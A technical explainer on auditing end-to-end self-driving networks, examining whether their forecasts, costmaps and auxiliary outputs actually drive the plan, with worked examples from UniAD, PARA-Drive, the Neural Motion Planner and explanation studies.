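# Auditing what an end-to-end driving network predicts about other road users from its costmaps, waypoints and forecasts

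## What an audit of motion prediction has to establish

In end-to-end driving, a single neural network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into a driving plan or control commands. The older approach uses a chain of separate modules. Perception locates the cars, people and lanes around the vehicle, prediction estimates where the moving ones will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering and braking. Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 Grand Challenge run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had about thirty modules in six layers (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, 2020). An engineer who wants to know why a modular car failed to brake can check where the prediction module placed each pedestrian two seconds ahead. The planner used those same predictions to produce its plan.

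The drawback is that the chain loses information. A perception module that reduces every road user to a box passes on only the box. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A trained network could learn to use the reflection, which is unavailable to a planner that receives only boxes.

In an end-to-end network, the stages exchange internal numbers, called features, and training adjusts all the stages together to improve the driving. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) stresses that such a network need not be a black box that outputs only a plan. Many still produce outputs in the same form as those of the old modules. UniAD, an influential network from 2023, performs detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting before it plans. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues,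 2026) accordingly counts a system as end-to-end when the driving objective shapes its parts, however many there are. An auditor may therefore still have a prediction to read, but can no longer assume that the plan came from it.

Most of these networks learn by imitation. Engineers record human or expert drivers and adjust the network until its plans match what the drivers did. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, nearly always in a simulator, and training favours choices that earn a reward, such as a reward for making progress without a collision. Neither method by itself requires the network to output predictions about other road users. If the recorded drivers slowed whenever someone walked towards the kerb, the network may learn to slow in such scenes too. It may also hold information about where the person is heading without having to output it, which is called implicit motion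 prediction.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose the ego vehicle, the car the network drives, is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a street with a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian, visible only through the van's windows, is walking towards the road and will step into the lane in 1.5 seconds, 25 metres ahead of the car's current position. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach that point in 2.5 seconds, when the pedestrian will be about in the middle of the lane.

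Firm braking, at 5 metres per second squared, stops the car in 10 metres. If braking starts only when the pedestrian enters the lane, the car has already covered 15 metres and has exactly 10 left. If the brakes then take half a second to take hold, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. If the car had anticipated the crossing and braked half as hard from the start, it would have stopped after 20 metres, with 5 to spare.

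Much driving doesn't require predicting what other road users will do. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic simulators use to move their background cars, sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the car in front and a desired safe distance. It has no term for what the car in front will do next. Chen and colleagues consider it too crude for complex city traffic, but also observe that most drives are repetitive, with the car following its lane for long stretches. On those stretches, a car that simply follows the one ahead at a distance takes much the same path as a careful human driver would.

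Training on such recordings can teach a network even cruder rules. Speed changes little from one moment to the next, so a network that receives its current speed as an input can learn simply to repeat it. Tampuu and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and its symptom is a car that tends to stay still after stopping. Guan and colleagues report that models can also do well on benchmarks of recorded driving while relying heavily on the ego vehicle's own motion and little on what the cameras show, so a good score does not establish that a model anticipates what other road users will do.

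### What there is to read

The plan usually consists of waypoints, which are future positions of the ego vehicle at fixed time steps. If the waypoints are half a second apart, a car that keeps its speed past the van has them at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres ahead. Under the gentler braking they get closer together, at 4.7, 8.8, 12.2, 15.0, 17.2 and 18.8 metres. An auditor can tell from these waypoints that the car will slow, but not whether it will slow for the pedestrian or for a red light further on.

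A forecast gives another road user's future positions. Here, it places the pedestrian at the kerb after one second and in the lane after two. Some networks output several alternative forecasts with a probability for each, such as 0.7 for stepping out and 0.3 for waiting.

A costmap is a top-down grid in which each cell holds the cost of the ego vehicle being there. A cost volume has one such grid for each future time step. For the van scene, a good cost volume would have low costs at the crossing point during the first second and high costs from 1.5 seconds onwards. A planner would add up the costs along many candidate paths and choose the path with the lowest total cost. Tampuu and colleagues describe an early network of this type, in which training lowered the cost of the path the human driver took and raised the cost of random paths.

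Each output comes from a head, the last layers of the network, which turn features into that output. Several heads commonly share the same features, so the plan, the forecast and a map of the road can all be produced from one set of numbers computed from the cameras. Any readable output other than the executed command is an auxiliary output. Engineers add such outputs largely to help training, because labelled pedestrians and lanes give the network more to learn from than a single recorded path does, and the ability to inspect the network is often a by-product. Chen and colleagues found that in most imitation-learning networks with readable extra predictions, those predictions have "no explicit impact on final driving decisions", and that some others use them only for an added safety check.

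### Four questions

An audit of motion prediction has four things to find out, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

- Presence: do the features contain information about where other road users will go?
- Report: does the readable output give that information correctly?
- Use: does the plan depend on the information?
- Timing: is the information there early enough to act on?

A network's features may lack information about motion because motion is hard to recover from a single camera image. Chen and colleagues noted that leading imitation-learning networks still took only one image, to keep them from copying their own past motion. Such a network could use the pedestrian's posture but could not observe the walking. With several images, the features may hold the direction of movement, and may keep it while part of the van hides the person. Researchers can test whether the features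 hold this information with a probe, a small model trained on the frozen network's features.

A forecast can be wrong even when the shared features contain the necessary information, because the forecast head still has to extract it. A head trained mainly on people in plain view may predict that a half-hidden pedestrian will stay at the kerb for the next three seconds. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that a failed auxiliary output might mean that the shared features, and therefore the plan, lacked the information. That is a reasonable first guess, but the planning head reads the same features through different layers, so the car may brake for a pedestrian whose forecast shows no movement. Such a forecast is not faithful, because it does not report the information on which the plan depends.

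Even if the forecast correctly puts the pedestrian in the lane after two seconds, the waypoints may continue at 5-metre intervals straight through the crossing point, because the planning head relies almost entirely on the car's current speed. An auditor can see that mismatch. The problem is harder to detect if a car ahead happens to brake as the pedestrian approaches. The ego vehicle slows to keep its distance while the forecast correctly shows the pedestrian stepping out, so anyone watching the screen will assume it slowed for the pedestrian. Without the car ahead, it would have driven on. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the scene or the features, can show whether the ego vehicle slowed because of the pedestrian or the car ahead.

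A plan can also depend on a correct forecast but change too late. Suppose the forecast switches from waiting to stepping out only when the pedestrian's foot is on the road, and the plan responds at once. The forecast and plan agree throughout, but with the half-second brake delay the car still arrives at 25 km/h. Under the same assumptions, the plan needs the information within the first second, while the pedestrian is still behind the van. An audit will miss this problem if it checks whether the forecast was right but not when it became right.

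### Recordings and simulators

In open-loop testing, engineers feed the network recorded sensor data and compare its plan with what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on what happens in the recording. If the human braked gently for the pedestrian and the network plans to continue at constant speed, its six waypoints are off by 4.7 metres on average. This large error becomes about 5 millimetres when averaged over a thousand otherwise perfect scenes.

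Closed-loop testing lets the network drive, usually in a simulator, so each action changes what the sensors pick up next, and the failure appears as a collision. The two kinds of test can disagree badly. Tampuu and colleagues cite an experiment on 45 older driving models in which squared error against recorded commands correlated only weakly with the rate of successful closed-loop trips (r = 0.39), while the correlation for absolute error was above 0.6. Guan and colleagues report that more recent open-loop scores that include safety match closed-loop results better than plain distance does, but still rank some models differently.

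A network can pass a closed-loop test without any information about where a pedestrian is going. For example, a network that creeps past every parked van will avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind one.

Four datasets and simulators recur in this work:

- nuScenes is a collection of real drives with camera, lidar and radar data, maps and labelled objects, much used for open-loop tests of plans.
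- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds recorded tracks of road users together with maps, for training and scoring forecasts.
- CARLA is a simulator with computer-generated towns, and Bench2Drive is a standard set of closed-loop tests that runs in it.
- HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would pick up wherever the network steers.

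Real recordings have realistic images, but the road users in them cannot respond to the ego vehicle. In CARLA, road users can respond, but their behaviour and the images are artificial. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend at least one test on recordings and one in simulation before making a strong claim about a planner.

### Where end-to-end driving stands in 2026

Research has moved well past networks that only imitate steering. Guan and colleagues, whose literature search ran to June 2026, describe two growing lines of work. World models predict how the scene will develop, in some systems separately for each candidate plan, and vision-language-action models connect reasoning in words with the choice of a path. Both can give an auditor more outputs to examine, but the auditor still has to establish whether the plan depends on them. Public evidence of safety still consists mostly of benchmark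 results, with little formal proof.

End-to-end driving networks are getting closer to commercial use. The chip maker Nvidia presented its Alpamayo driving models on 29 September 2026 at the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit, an industry meeting organised by the trade publications Nikkei xTECH and Nikkei Automotive. Nikkei Business covered the meeting in *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026).

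Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia announced in August, has 34 billion parameters, and engineers compress it to about 2 billion for use in a car. Nikkei Business describes a design in which this model and a conventional driving program each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks between them in real time. An auditor has to record which trajectory the car followed, because the network's forecast, even if faithful, doesn't explain a manoeuvre that the conventional program planned. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, beginning with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

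Driverless services are already running, though companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell how far their software is end-to-end. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng now carries robotaxi passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. The reasons, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, were that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones and that one had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell whether Waymo's software had no information about what the patrol vehicles would do next, or had forecast their movement correctly and planned to pass anyway.

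## How each auxiliary output is connected to the plan

Before scoring a forecast, an auditor should find out whether the plan could depend on it. To do this, the auditor draws the network's computation graph, a diagram of which numbers the software computes from which others. The auditor starts from the waypoints the car will follow and works backwards through the code, noting what each step reads, until every path ends at a sensor or a fixed setting. If the decoded forecast is on none of those paths, an error in it cannot have changed the plan.

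The code shows how outputs are connected to the plan more reliably than the labels researchers give their designs. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes its network as forecasting and planning in parallel, but *DriveTransformer* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2025) counts the same network among those that still work in sequence. The connections may also differ between training and driving, so the auditor needs a graph for each.

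Five kinds of connection matter here. They differ in what happens to the plan if someone overwrites the readable output but leaves everything computed before it unchanged. For example, someone might move the forecast pedestrian back to the kerb.

| Connection | What the planner reads | Does overwriting the output change the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| The output decides the plan | The output | Yes, if it changes which path scores best |
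| The output corrects the plan | Features first, then the output | Only in scenes where the correction acts |
| A forecasting module passes features to the planner | The module's features | No |
| Parallel heads read shared features | The shared features | No |
| Engineers add a decoder after training | Nothing from the decoder | No |

One network can combine several of these, and UniAD does.

### A cost volume that decides the plan

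Some planners, including an early one called the Neural Motion Planner, choose the path with the lowest total cost in a cost volume. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, suppose every cell costs 1 except the crossing point at 2.5 seconds, which costs 9. The constant-speed path passes through that cell, so its six waypoints total 14. The gently braking path totals 8, including a penalty of 2 for slow progress, so the planner chooses it. If the crossing point also cost 1, the constant-speed path would total 6 and the planner would choose that instead. The auditor can therefore state that this one cell made the car brake.

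This connection supports a stronger conclusion than the others do, but it has two limitations. The cell may have a high cost because the network expects the pedestrian there, or because it assigns a high cost to any stretch of road beside a parked van. The planner can also only pick from the paths on its list, so if none of them includes braking in time, the car can hit the pedestrian even when the costs are correct.

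### A forecast that corrects the plan

UniAD first generates waypoints and then corrects them. One of its heads predicts occupancy, a grid of where other road users will probably be at each future time step. An optimiser then pushes the waypoints away from the cells predicted to be occupied. An auditor can see how this prediction changed the plan in a given scene by logging the waypoints before and after the correction.

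A prediction can affect the plan without improving it. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues removed and added connections in UniAD and tested each version open-loop on nuScenes. Removing the optimiser reduced the rate of collisions with recorded road users from 0.40% to 0.16%, and the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.83 to 0.74 metres. Sun and colleagues, who count collisions differently, found a rate of 0.61% with the optimiser and 0.25% without it. The optimiser is not used in training, and Weng and colleagues saw it produce zigzag paths near groups of objects.

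Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, ran UniAD closed-loop in Bench2Drive, with a simulator that kept applying the car's last controls while the network computed. Removing the whole occupancy module raised the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for violations, by 16.94%. They attribute the gain to faster computation. The optimiser runs only when the occupancy head predicts a possible collision, and it can then take more than 150 milliseconds, in which time a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 1.5 metres. Because even a correct prediction can use up the time the car needs to react, the higher score doesn't mean that the occupancy predictions were wrong.

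SparseDrive uses its decoded forecasts more simply. It scores several candidate plans, sets the score to zero for any that would collide with a road user's forecast position, and follows the highest-scoring one. In the van scene, the zeroing step eliminates the constant-speed plan if the pedestrian is forecast to be in the lane, but not if the pedestrian is forecast to stay at the kerb. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08% and left the average distance from the human path at 0.61 metres, so it probably changed few plans. An auditor can find the changed plans by running the selection with and without the step. What the program does when every candidate scores zero is also worth looking up.

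### Features passed on in place of the forecast

UniAD's forecasting module has a second link to the planner, which bypasses the decoded forecast. The module keeps a list of numbers, called a query, for each road user, and a decoder turns each query into a path that a person can read. The planner receives query features instead of these paths, together with the bird's-eye-view features, a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above. VAD, another widely used network from 2023, also passes queries to its planner, and it has no occupancy head. In both networks, changing the decoded paths would not change the planned waypoints.

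The forecast is still useful evidence because it comes from the same queries as the plan, but the queries contain more information than the forecast. Weng and colleagues measured the difference by removing the planner's access to the bird's-eye-view features. Given only a high-level command such as "turn left", its plans missed the human path by 4.66 metres on average. The error fell to 1.10 metres when they supplied the decoded boxes from the forecasting module, and to 0.54 metres when they supplied the queries instead, practically the same as with every input restored. Collision rates were 0.97% with the boxes and 0.14% with the queries.

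Boxes often omit how uncertain a detection was, which Tampuu and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the modular chain. If UniAD brakes for the half-hidden pedestrian although it forecasts that the pedestrian will stay at the kerb, the planner may have used information in the query that the decoder dropped, or it may have detected the pedestrian from the bird's-eye-view features without needing the query.

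In the closed-loop tests, removing UniAD's forecasting module clearly lowered the driving score. Removing either the forecasting or the map module from VAD cut the score by more than 33% in most cases. Ji and colleagues conclude that predicting other road users' paths is essential for dealing with traffic. Their result is evidence that the planner needs the module, but removing the module also removes its queries, so the test can't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of whatever else the queries contain.

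### Parallel heads

PARA-Drive is the network that Weng and colleagues designed on the basis of their experiments. Its heads for the map, the forecasts, the occupancy and the plan all read the same bird's-eye-view features, and the planning head reads nothing from the other three. Apart from the features, it receives only data about the ego vehicle, such as the route command. These are the main steps that led to the design, all tested open-loop:

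| Version of the network | Collision rate (%) | Average distance from the human path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| UniAD without the optimiser and without the link from map to forecasts | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| As above, but the planner reads only bird's-eye-view features | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| As above, with no map head in training | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| With no forecast head in training (map head restored) | 0.60 | 0.86 |
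| With no occupancy head in training (other heads restored) | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Planning from the bird's-eye-view features alone was slightly worse than planning from both those features and the forecast queries, but still much better than the original UniAD. Leaving the forecast head out of training tripled the collision rate. Leaving out the map head did not worsen these two measures, but the share of waypoints in the wrong lane rose from 1.20% to 3.03%.

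Once trained, PARA-Drive can drive with its map, forecast and occupancy heads switched off, which makes it 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. The waypoints stay the same because they are computed without any output from those heads, so the forecast cannot be a cause of the plan. During training, however, forecast errors led to changes in the shared layers as well as the forecast head, and the features came to hold more information that the planner could use. Training on forecasts therefore improved this network's plans, but an engineer cannot truthfully say that the car braked because of the forecast on the screen.

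An auditor can try the same test on any network by switching a head off, replaying a recording and comparing the waypoints digit by digit. The replay should cover many consecutive frames, because some networks carry information from one frame to the next. DriveTransformer, for example, stores its queries and reads them again later.

Accurate forecasts don't show that the plan depends on them. With the same image-processing layers, PARA-Drive's forecasts were off by 0.72 metres and UniAD's by 0.73, counting only the most accurate of the alternative forecasts for each road user.

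Tasks described as "parallel" can also exchange a good deal of information. In DriveTransformer, the queries for road users, the map and the ego vehicle exchange information at every layer. In SparseDrive, the features of the ego vehicle and other road users exchange information before either forecasts or plans are decoded. In networks like these, unlike in PARA-Drive, the plan can depend on what the other road users' queries contain, even if the planner never takes their decoded paths as input.

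The table's results are open-loop only, which Weng and colleagues name as a limitation. Its rows also compare networks trained with different connections. A planner trained without forecast queries can learn to get the same information from the bird's-eye-view features, so its good score doesn't show that the planner in the original UniAD made no use of the queries.

### A correct forecast and a crash

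A correct forecast can accompany a dangerous plan, as an invented network with two features shows. Feature 1 is the free gap ahead two seconds from now, in metres. Feature 2 is the ego vehicle's speed. The forecast head outputs feature 1. The planning head sets the average speed for the next two seconds to 0.9 times feature 2 and doesn't use feature 1.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second plans to average 9 metres per second over the next two seconds, so it would travel 18 metres. This is safe if the gap to the car in front is 20 metres. If the car in front brakes hard and the gap falls to 5 metres, the forecast correctly changes to 5 metres, but the plan stays at 18 metres and the first car hits it.

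Recordings of ordinary driving may never reveal the fault. If the recorded drivers always kept a two-second gap, they would have had 20 metres at 10 metres per second and 30 metres at 15. A planner that used 90% of the gap would have planned 18 and 27 metres, and so would the planner that uses only speed. Forecast and plan would rise and fall together in every scene, so training would not favour either planner. Their plans differ only when the gap changes and the speed does not. With 5 metres free, the planner that uses the gap would plan to travel 4.5 metres, whatever its speed.

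The computation graph reveals this fault, because no line runs from feature 1 to the plan. It would not reveal a connection that is too weak. Suppose the planned distance is 1.7 times the speed plus 0.05 times the gap. At 10 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres, the plan is again 18 metres. When the gap falls to 5 metres, the plan shrinks only to 17.25 metres and the car still crashes, because the plan depends too little on the gap. An auditor can use the graph to rule out an influence, but has to measure the strength of any connection it shows.

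### When an auxiliary head fails

Tampuu and colleagues infer from a failed auxiliary output that the shared features lack the information, but this inference is only as reliable as the head that failed. Suppose someone is about to cross in each of 100 scenes, and the features lack this information in 20 of them. A good head misses 19 of those 20 people and 8 of the other 80, so 19 of its 27 failures (70%) come from missing information. A weak head that also misses 19 of the 20, but 32 of the 80, has 51 failures, and only 37% of them come from missing information. A failed forecast from the weak head is therefore more likely than one from the good head to mean that the head missed information in the features that the planner could have used.

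The inference also assumes that both heads start from the same features, and the graph may show that they don't. SparseDrive builds its ego features partly from the front camera's image features. Sun and colleagues say they did this partly so that the planner might react to obstacles the detector misses. In that design, a missing forecast is weaker evidence that the planner lacked the information.

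Comparing whole networks also gives the suggestion little support. With the smaller image-processing layers that Weng and colleagues mainly used, PARA-Drive's forecasts were worse than UniAD's (errors of 0.89 metres against 0.73), but its plans were closer to the human path (0.56 metres against 0.83). This is not a clean test, because the two networks differ in other ways, but it shows that worse forecasts can go with better plans.

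A head that succeeds is easier to interpret than one that fails, because its success shows that the features it reads contain the information. As in the two-feature network, the plan may or may not use that information.

### Concept scores tried on a real car

Some designs try to tie the readable output to the plan by making it part of the decision. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) modified Motional's experimental planner, which receives a description of the scene from a separate perception system, then generates and scores 146 candidate paths. Their version, CW-Net, turns each candidate's features into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and ranks the candidates using only those concept scores. In simulation, CW-Net drove practically as well as the original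 planner.

The plan therefore depends on the concept scores, but a score may not match its name. On held-out data, average precision was 23%, so the classifier was usually wrong when it reported a concept. For "close to another vehicle", precision was 10%. Yet CW-Net picked the original planner's path about 95% of the time. A few mostly inaccurate labels are unlikely to make that possible, so the scores probably carry information that their names do not describe. The concepts also describe only the current situation, not where road users will go next.

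The team then tried the system on a real car with a safety driver, on a closed course and a private lot. The car kept stopping at one spot next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar pattern of scores. That rules out the cone, and since the system used the scores to choose the path, a falsely detected vehicle is a good explanation.

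Another test used a variant in which the original planner drove and the concept classifier only ran alongside it, as a decoder added after training. The car got stuck beside parked vehicles with a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved it further away, the score fell and the car set off. The classifier's scores could not have stopped the car in this variant. The test is evidence that the car's position mattered, and the score may have changed only because the position did.

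In the tests with a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. Separate rule-based software had stopped the car. An auditor's graph therefore has to include every component between the planner and the brakes.

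The team also showed videos of these events to 120 people online. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guess than those who saw a generic explanation (3.37 versus 5.46 on a seven-point scale). The study also included a fourth event, in which the car braked for no visible reason and the display again pointed to a stopped vehicle. The team left this event out of the results after finding that the real cause was a failure in the part that generates candidate paths. The explanation had swayed participants in that case too. Their answers are evidence that people accept such explanations, but the answers would have been much the same if the explanations had been false.

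### A language decoder added after training

In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) first train a driving network (UniAD or VAD), freeze it, and then train a language model to describe the drive from the network's bird's-eye-view features, queries and planned waypoints. The text cannot influence the plan, so its value to an auditor depends entirely on how accurately it describes what happened inside the network.

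To improve that accuracy, the training includes exercises in which the language model states how many road users the network has detected, the position and speed of one of them, and the waypoints the network has planned. The correct answers are the network's own outputs, even where those are wrong about the street, which suits an audit of what the network computed. With the exercises, the average difference between the ego vehicle's stated and planned positions after two seconds fell from 10.12 to 2.98 metres. For the positions of other road users, the error fell from 10.01 to 1.22 metres.

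Three metres is still a lot in the van scene, where the constant-speed plan and the gently braking plan are only 5 metres apart after two seconds, so the text could easily fail to distinguish them. The exercises also leave out the forecasts, since they check a road user's position and speed but not the path the network expects it to take.

The language model learned the reasons in its text from people, who wrote down what the recorded car was doing and why in 34,000 nuScenes frames, for example that it was changing lanes to pass a red car. It therefore gives the reasons an observer would give for a human driver's manoeuvre, and the network may have planned the same manoeuvre for a different reason. Ding and colleagues also withheld the queries that contain the forecasts. In the UniAD version, one measure of similarity to the human explanations rose slightly, from 21.7 to 22.3, though others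 fell. In the VAD version, the same measure fell from 22.4 to 19.5. So, at least with UniAD, the language model can produce a plausible reason with little help from the forecasts.

Suppose the text reads "slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross". The alignment scores can support the claims that the network detected a pedestrian and that it planned to slow down. They provide no evidence that the pedestrian was the reason, since the car might have slowed for the vehicle in front.

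## Reading a learned costmap

When a cost volume decides the plan, the auditor can read the numbers that the planner used, but it is harder to find out why a particular cell has a high cost. In the Neural Motion Planner, for example, a neural network produces the costs, and several later planners tried to make such costs easier to explain. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, having first presented it at a conference in 2019.

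### From lidar to a plan

The network receives ten lidar sweeps covering one second. Each sweep is a cloud of points where laser pulses hit something. The software shifts all ten into the car's current coordinates, so a parked van stays in one place while a moving car leaves a trail. It then marks which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain a point. The cells are 20 centimetres wide, and the grid reaches about 70 metres ahead and behind and 40 metres to each side. Further layers hold a detailed map of lanes, lane boundaries, intersections and traffic lights.

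A shared backbone, the large first part of the network, turns this input into features. Two parallel heads use these features, and neither takes the other's output as input. One draws boxes around vehicles and forecasts their positions over the next three seconds. The other outputs the cost volume, which has one grid for each of seven time steps half a second apart.

The training labels cover only vehicles, so the forecast head has no output for pedestrians, including the one behind the van. An auditor may still see a high cost at the crossing point in the cost volume, with no matching forecast, if the features contain the pedestrian and the recorded drivers braked for people in that position.

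To plan, the software generates a large set of paths that the car could physically drive. Half are straight lines, a quarter are arcs of circles, and a quarter are clothoids, the curves a car follows when the driver turns the steering wheel at a steady rate. Each path gets one constant acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared. The plan is the path with the lowest total cost:

$$\mathbf{s}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{s}} \sum_t c^t(\mathbf{s}^t)$$

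Here $\mathbf{s}^t$ is the car's position at time step $t$, $c^t$ is the cost grid for that time step, and $\mathbf{s}^*$ is the plan. Finding the lowest-cost path among all drivable paths would take too long, so the planner picks the lowest-cost path in its sample.

Because each sampled path has a single acceleration, the sample can't include a plan that keeps its speed for a second and then brakes hard. If the planner chooses to brake gently, that may just be the closest available substitute for such a plan. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) also points out that the planner looks up only the cell under the centre of the car. To keep the front bumper away from a stopped lorry, the high costs therefore have to start some two metres before the lorry does. A wide band of high cost around a vehicle is thus no sign that the network is uncertain about where the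 vehicle will go.

### Training without a correct answer

Recordings supply the correct answer for a forecast, because they show where each vehicle went. They contain no correct answer for a cost, since nobody can measure what it should cost to be in a certain cell after 1.5 seconds. Zeng and colleagues train the cost volume by comparing paths instead. The path that the human drove should cost less than other paths through the same scene, by a margin that depends on how bad the other path is. For one recorded scene, the max-margin loss is

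$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{planning}} = \max_i \sum_t \left[\hat{c}^t - c_i^t + d_i^t + \gamma_i^t\right]_+$$

At time step $t$, $\hat{c}^t$ is the cost at the human driver's position and $c_i^t$ is the cost at the position on sampled path $i$. The distance between the two positions is $d_i^t$, and $\gamma_i^t$ is a fixed penalty that applies if the sampled path breaks a rule at that step, for example by moving off at a red light or hitting another vehicle. The bracket with the plus sign turns negative values into zero, and the maximum selects the sampled path that violates the margins most.

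Suppose the human braked gently and was 17.2 metres along the road after 2.5 seconds, while a sampled path at constant speed was at 25 metres, 7.8 metres further on. If the cost is 3 at the human's position and 9 at the sampled one, the bracket contains 3 − 9 + 7.8 = 1.8, so training will widen the gap in cost until it reaches 7.8. If the sampled path also hits a vehicle there, and the penalty is 10, the gap has to reach 17.8.

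A cell can therefore get a high cost just because the recorded driver was somewhere else. On an empty road, training requires the same cost gap for a path that stops 7.8 metres short of the human's position as for one that goes 7.8 metres too far. Only the penalty distinguishes dangerous deviations from harmless ones. The training program uses the other vehicles' recorded motion to apply this penalty, so information about that motion reaches the costs without passing through the forecast head.

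### Collisions and forecast errors

Zeng and colleagues tested the planner open-loop on 1,000 recorded scenarios from North American cities. They counted a collision when the planned path overlapped another vehicle's recorded position within three seconds.

| Planner | Distance from the human path at 3 s (m) | Collision rate by 3 s (%) | Plans crossing a solid yellow line by 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
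| Ego motion only | 2.025 | 1.81 | 6.73 |
| Imitation from lidar, map and ego motion | 1.923 | 1.72 | 5.38 |
| Following the car ahead | 2.797 | 2.39 | 0.64 |
| Hand-written costs | 2.990 | 2.21 | 5.02 |
| Neural Motion Planner | 2.353 | 0.78 | 2.99 |

The first baseline receives only the car's own past positions. It stays closer to the human path than the Neural Motion Planner does, but collides more than twice as often. Its training optimised only for distance from that path, and a score based on distance would have ranked it above the safer planner.

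The planner with hand-written costs uses detections and forecasts explicitly. It gives a cost of 0 to the roads ahead, 255 to detected objects and 100 to everything else. By two seconds it collides less often than the ego-motion baseline (0.22% against 0.54%), but by three seconds it collides more often. Worsening forecasts may be part of the reason, since the Neural Motion Planner's own forecast error grows from 0.45 metres at one second to 1.31 metres at three. But costs this crude would probably do badly even with perfect forecasts.

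An ablation, in which engineers remove one ingredient and train again, gives more information about what the forecasts contribute:

| Model | Trained on detections and forecasts | Rule penalty | Forecast error at 3 s (m) | Collision rate by 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | – | 1.42 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 5 (the full planner) | Yes | Yes | 1.31 | 0.78 |

Models 4 and 5 forecast equally well, but model 4 collides almost twice as often, so an auditor who saw only their forecasts could not tell the models apart.

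Zeng and colleagues conclude that training on detections and forecasts helps, but they compare model 2 with model 5, which also has the penalty. Comparing models 2 and 4 is fairer because they differ in whether training included detections and forecasts. Between those two models, the training lowers the collision rate by just 0.02 percentage points and traffic violations from 3.85% to 3.26%. Most of the improvement in collision avoidance therefore came from the penalty. Since the penalty depends on where other vehicles went, the cost volume most likely learned some motion prediction of its own.

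One ablation can't prove that forecasts are useless to a planner. Zeng and colleagues don't report a fourth model, trained with the penalty but without forecasts, and forecasts might help once the penalty is in place. They also give a single result for each model without error bars, so chance could hide a small effect. The finding doesn't carry over to PARA-Drive, whose collision rate tripled when Weng and colleagues left the forecast head out of training.

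### What a cost leaves open

Adding 5 to every cell in the grid for the third time step would not change which candidate path has the lowest total cost, because every path passes through exactly one cell of that grid and so every total rises by 5. Training would not reverse the change, because the loss contains only differences between costs in the same grid. Zeng and colleagues clip all costs to between −1,000 and 1,000 to stop them from drifting without limit, but within that range the zero point is arbitrary. A display that colours cells by their raw cost could therefore turn red at 1.5 seconds only because of an arbitrary offset. It is safer to subtract the cost at the planned position from every cell in the same grid and read the differences.

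Costs can also move from one time step to another without changing the total for any straight path. Among straight candidates that start at 10 metres per second and have constant acceleration, only the one with zero acceleration is 20 metres along after 2 seconds, and only that one is 25 metres along after 2.5 seconds. If the cost of the later point falls by 4 and that of the earlier point rises by 4, the totals for straight paths stay the same, but the map now shows the danger half a second earlier and 5 metres closer. The loss limits such shifts by requiring a gap at each time step separately, but it sets only a minimum for each gap, so any excess can sit at either step.

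Most cells receive no direct training signal from a given scene. The volume has 704 × 400 × 7 cells, nearly two million, and the loss for one scene uses at most 14 of them, seven on the human path and seven on the worst sampled path. The network fills in the others by generalising from similar places in other scenes. This works well on the road, where sampled paths are common, but a low cost in the middle of a building means very little.

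Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied this problem in general form. They try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, in the form of a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Sadat and colleagues describe max-margin training as closely related to these methods. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may explain the same behaviour. At the extreme, a reward that is equal everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and so fits any driver. The margins in the Neural Motion Planner's loss exclude that case, but not subtler forms of the ambiguity.

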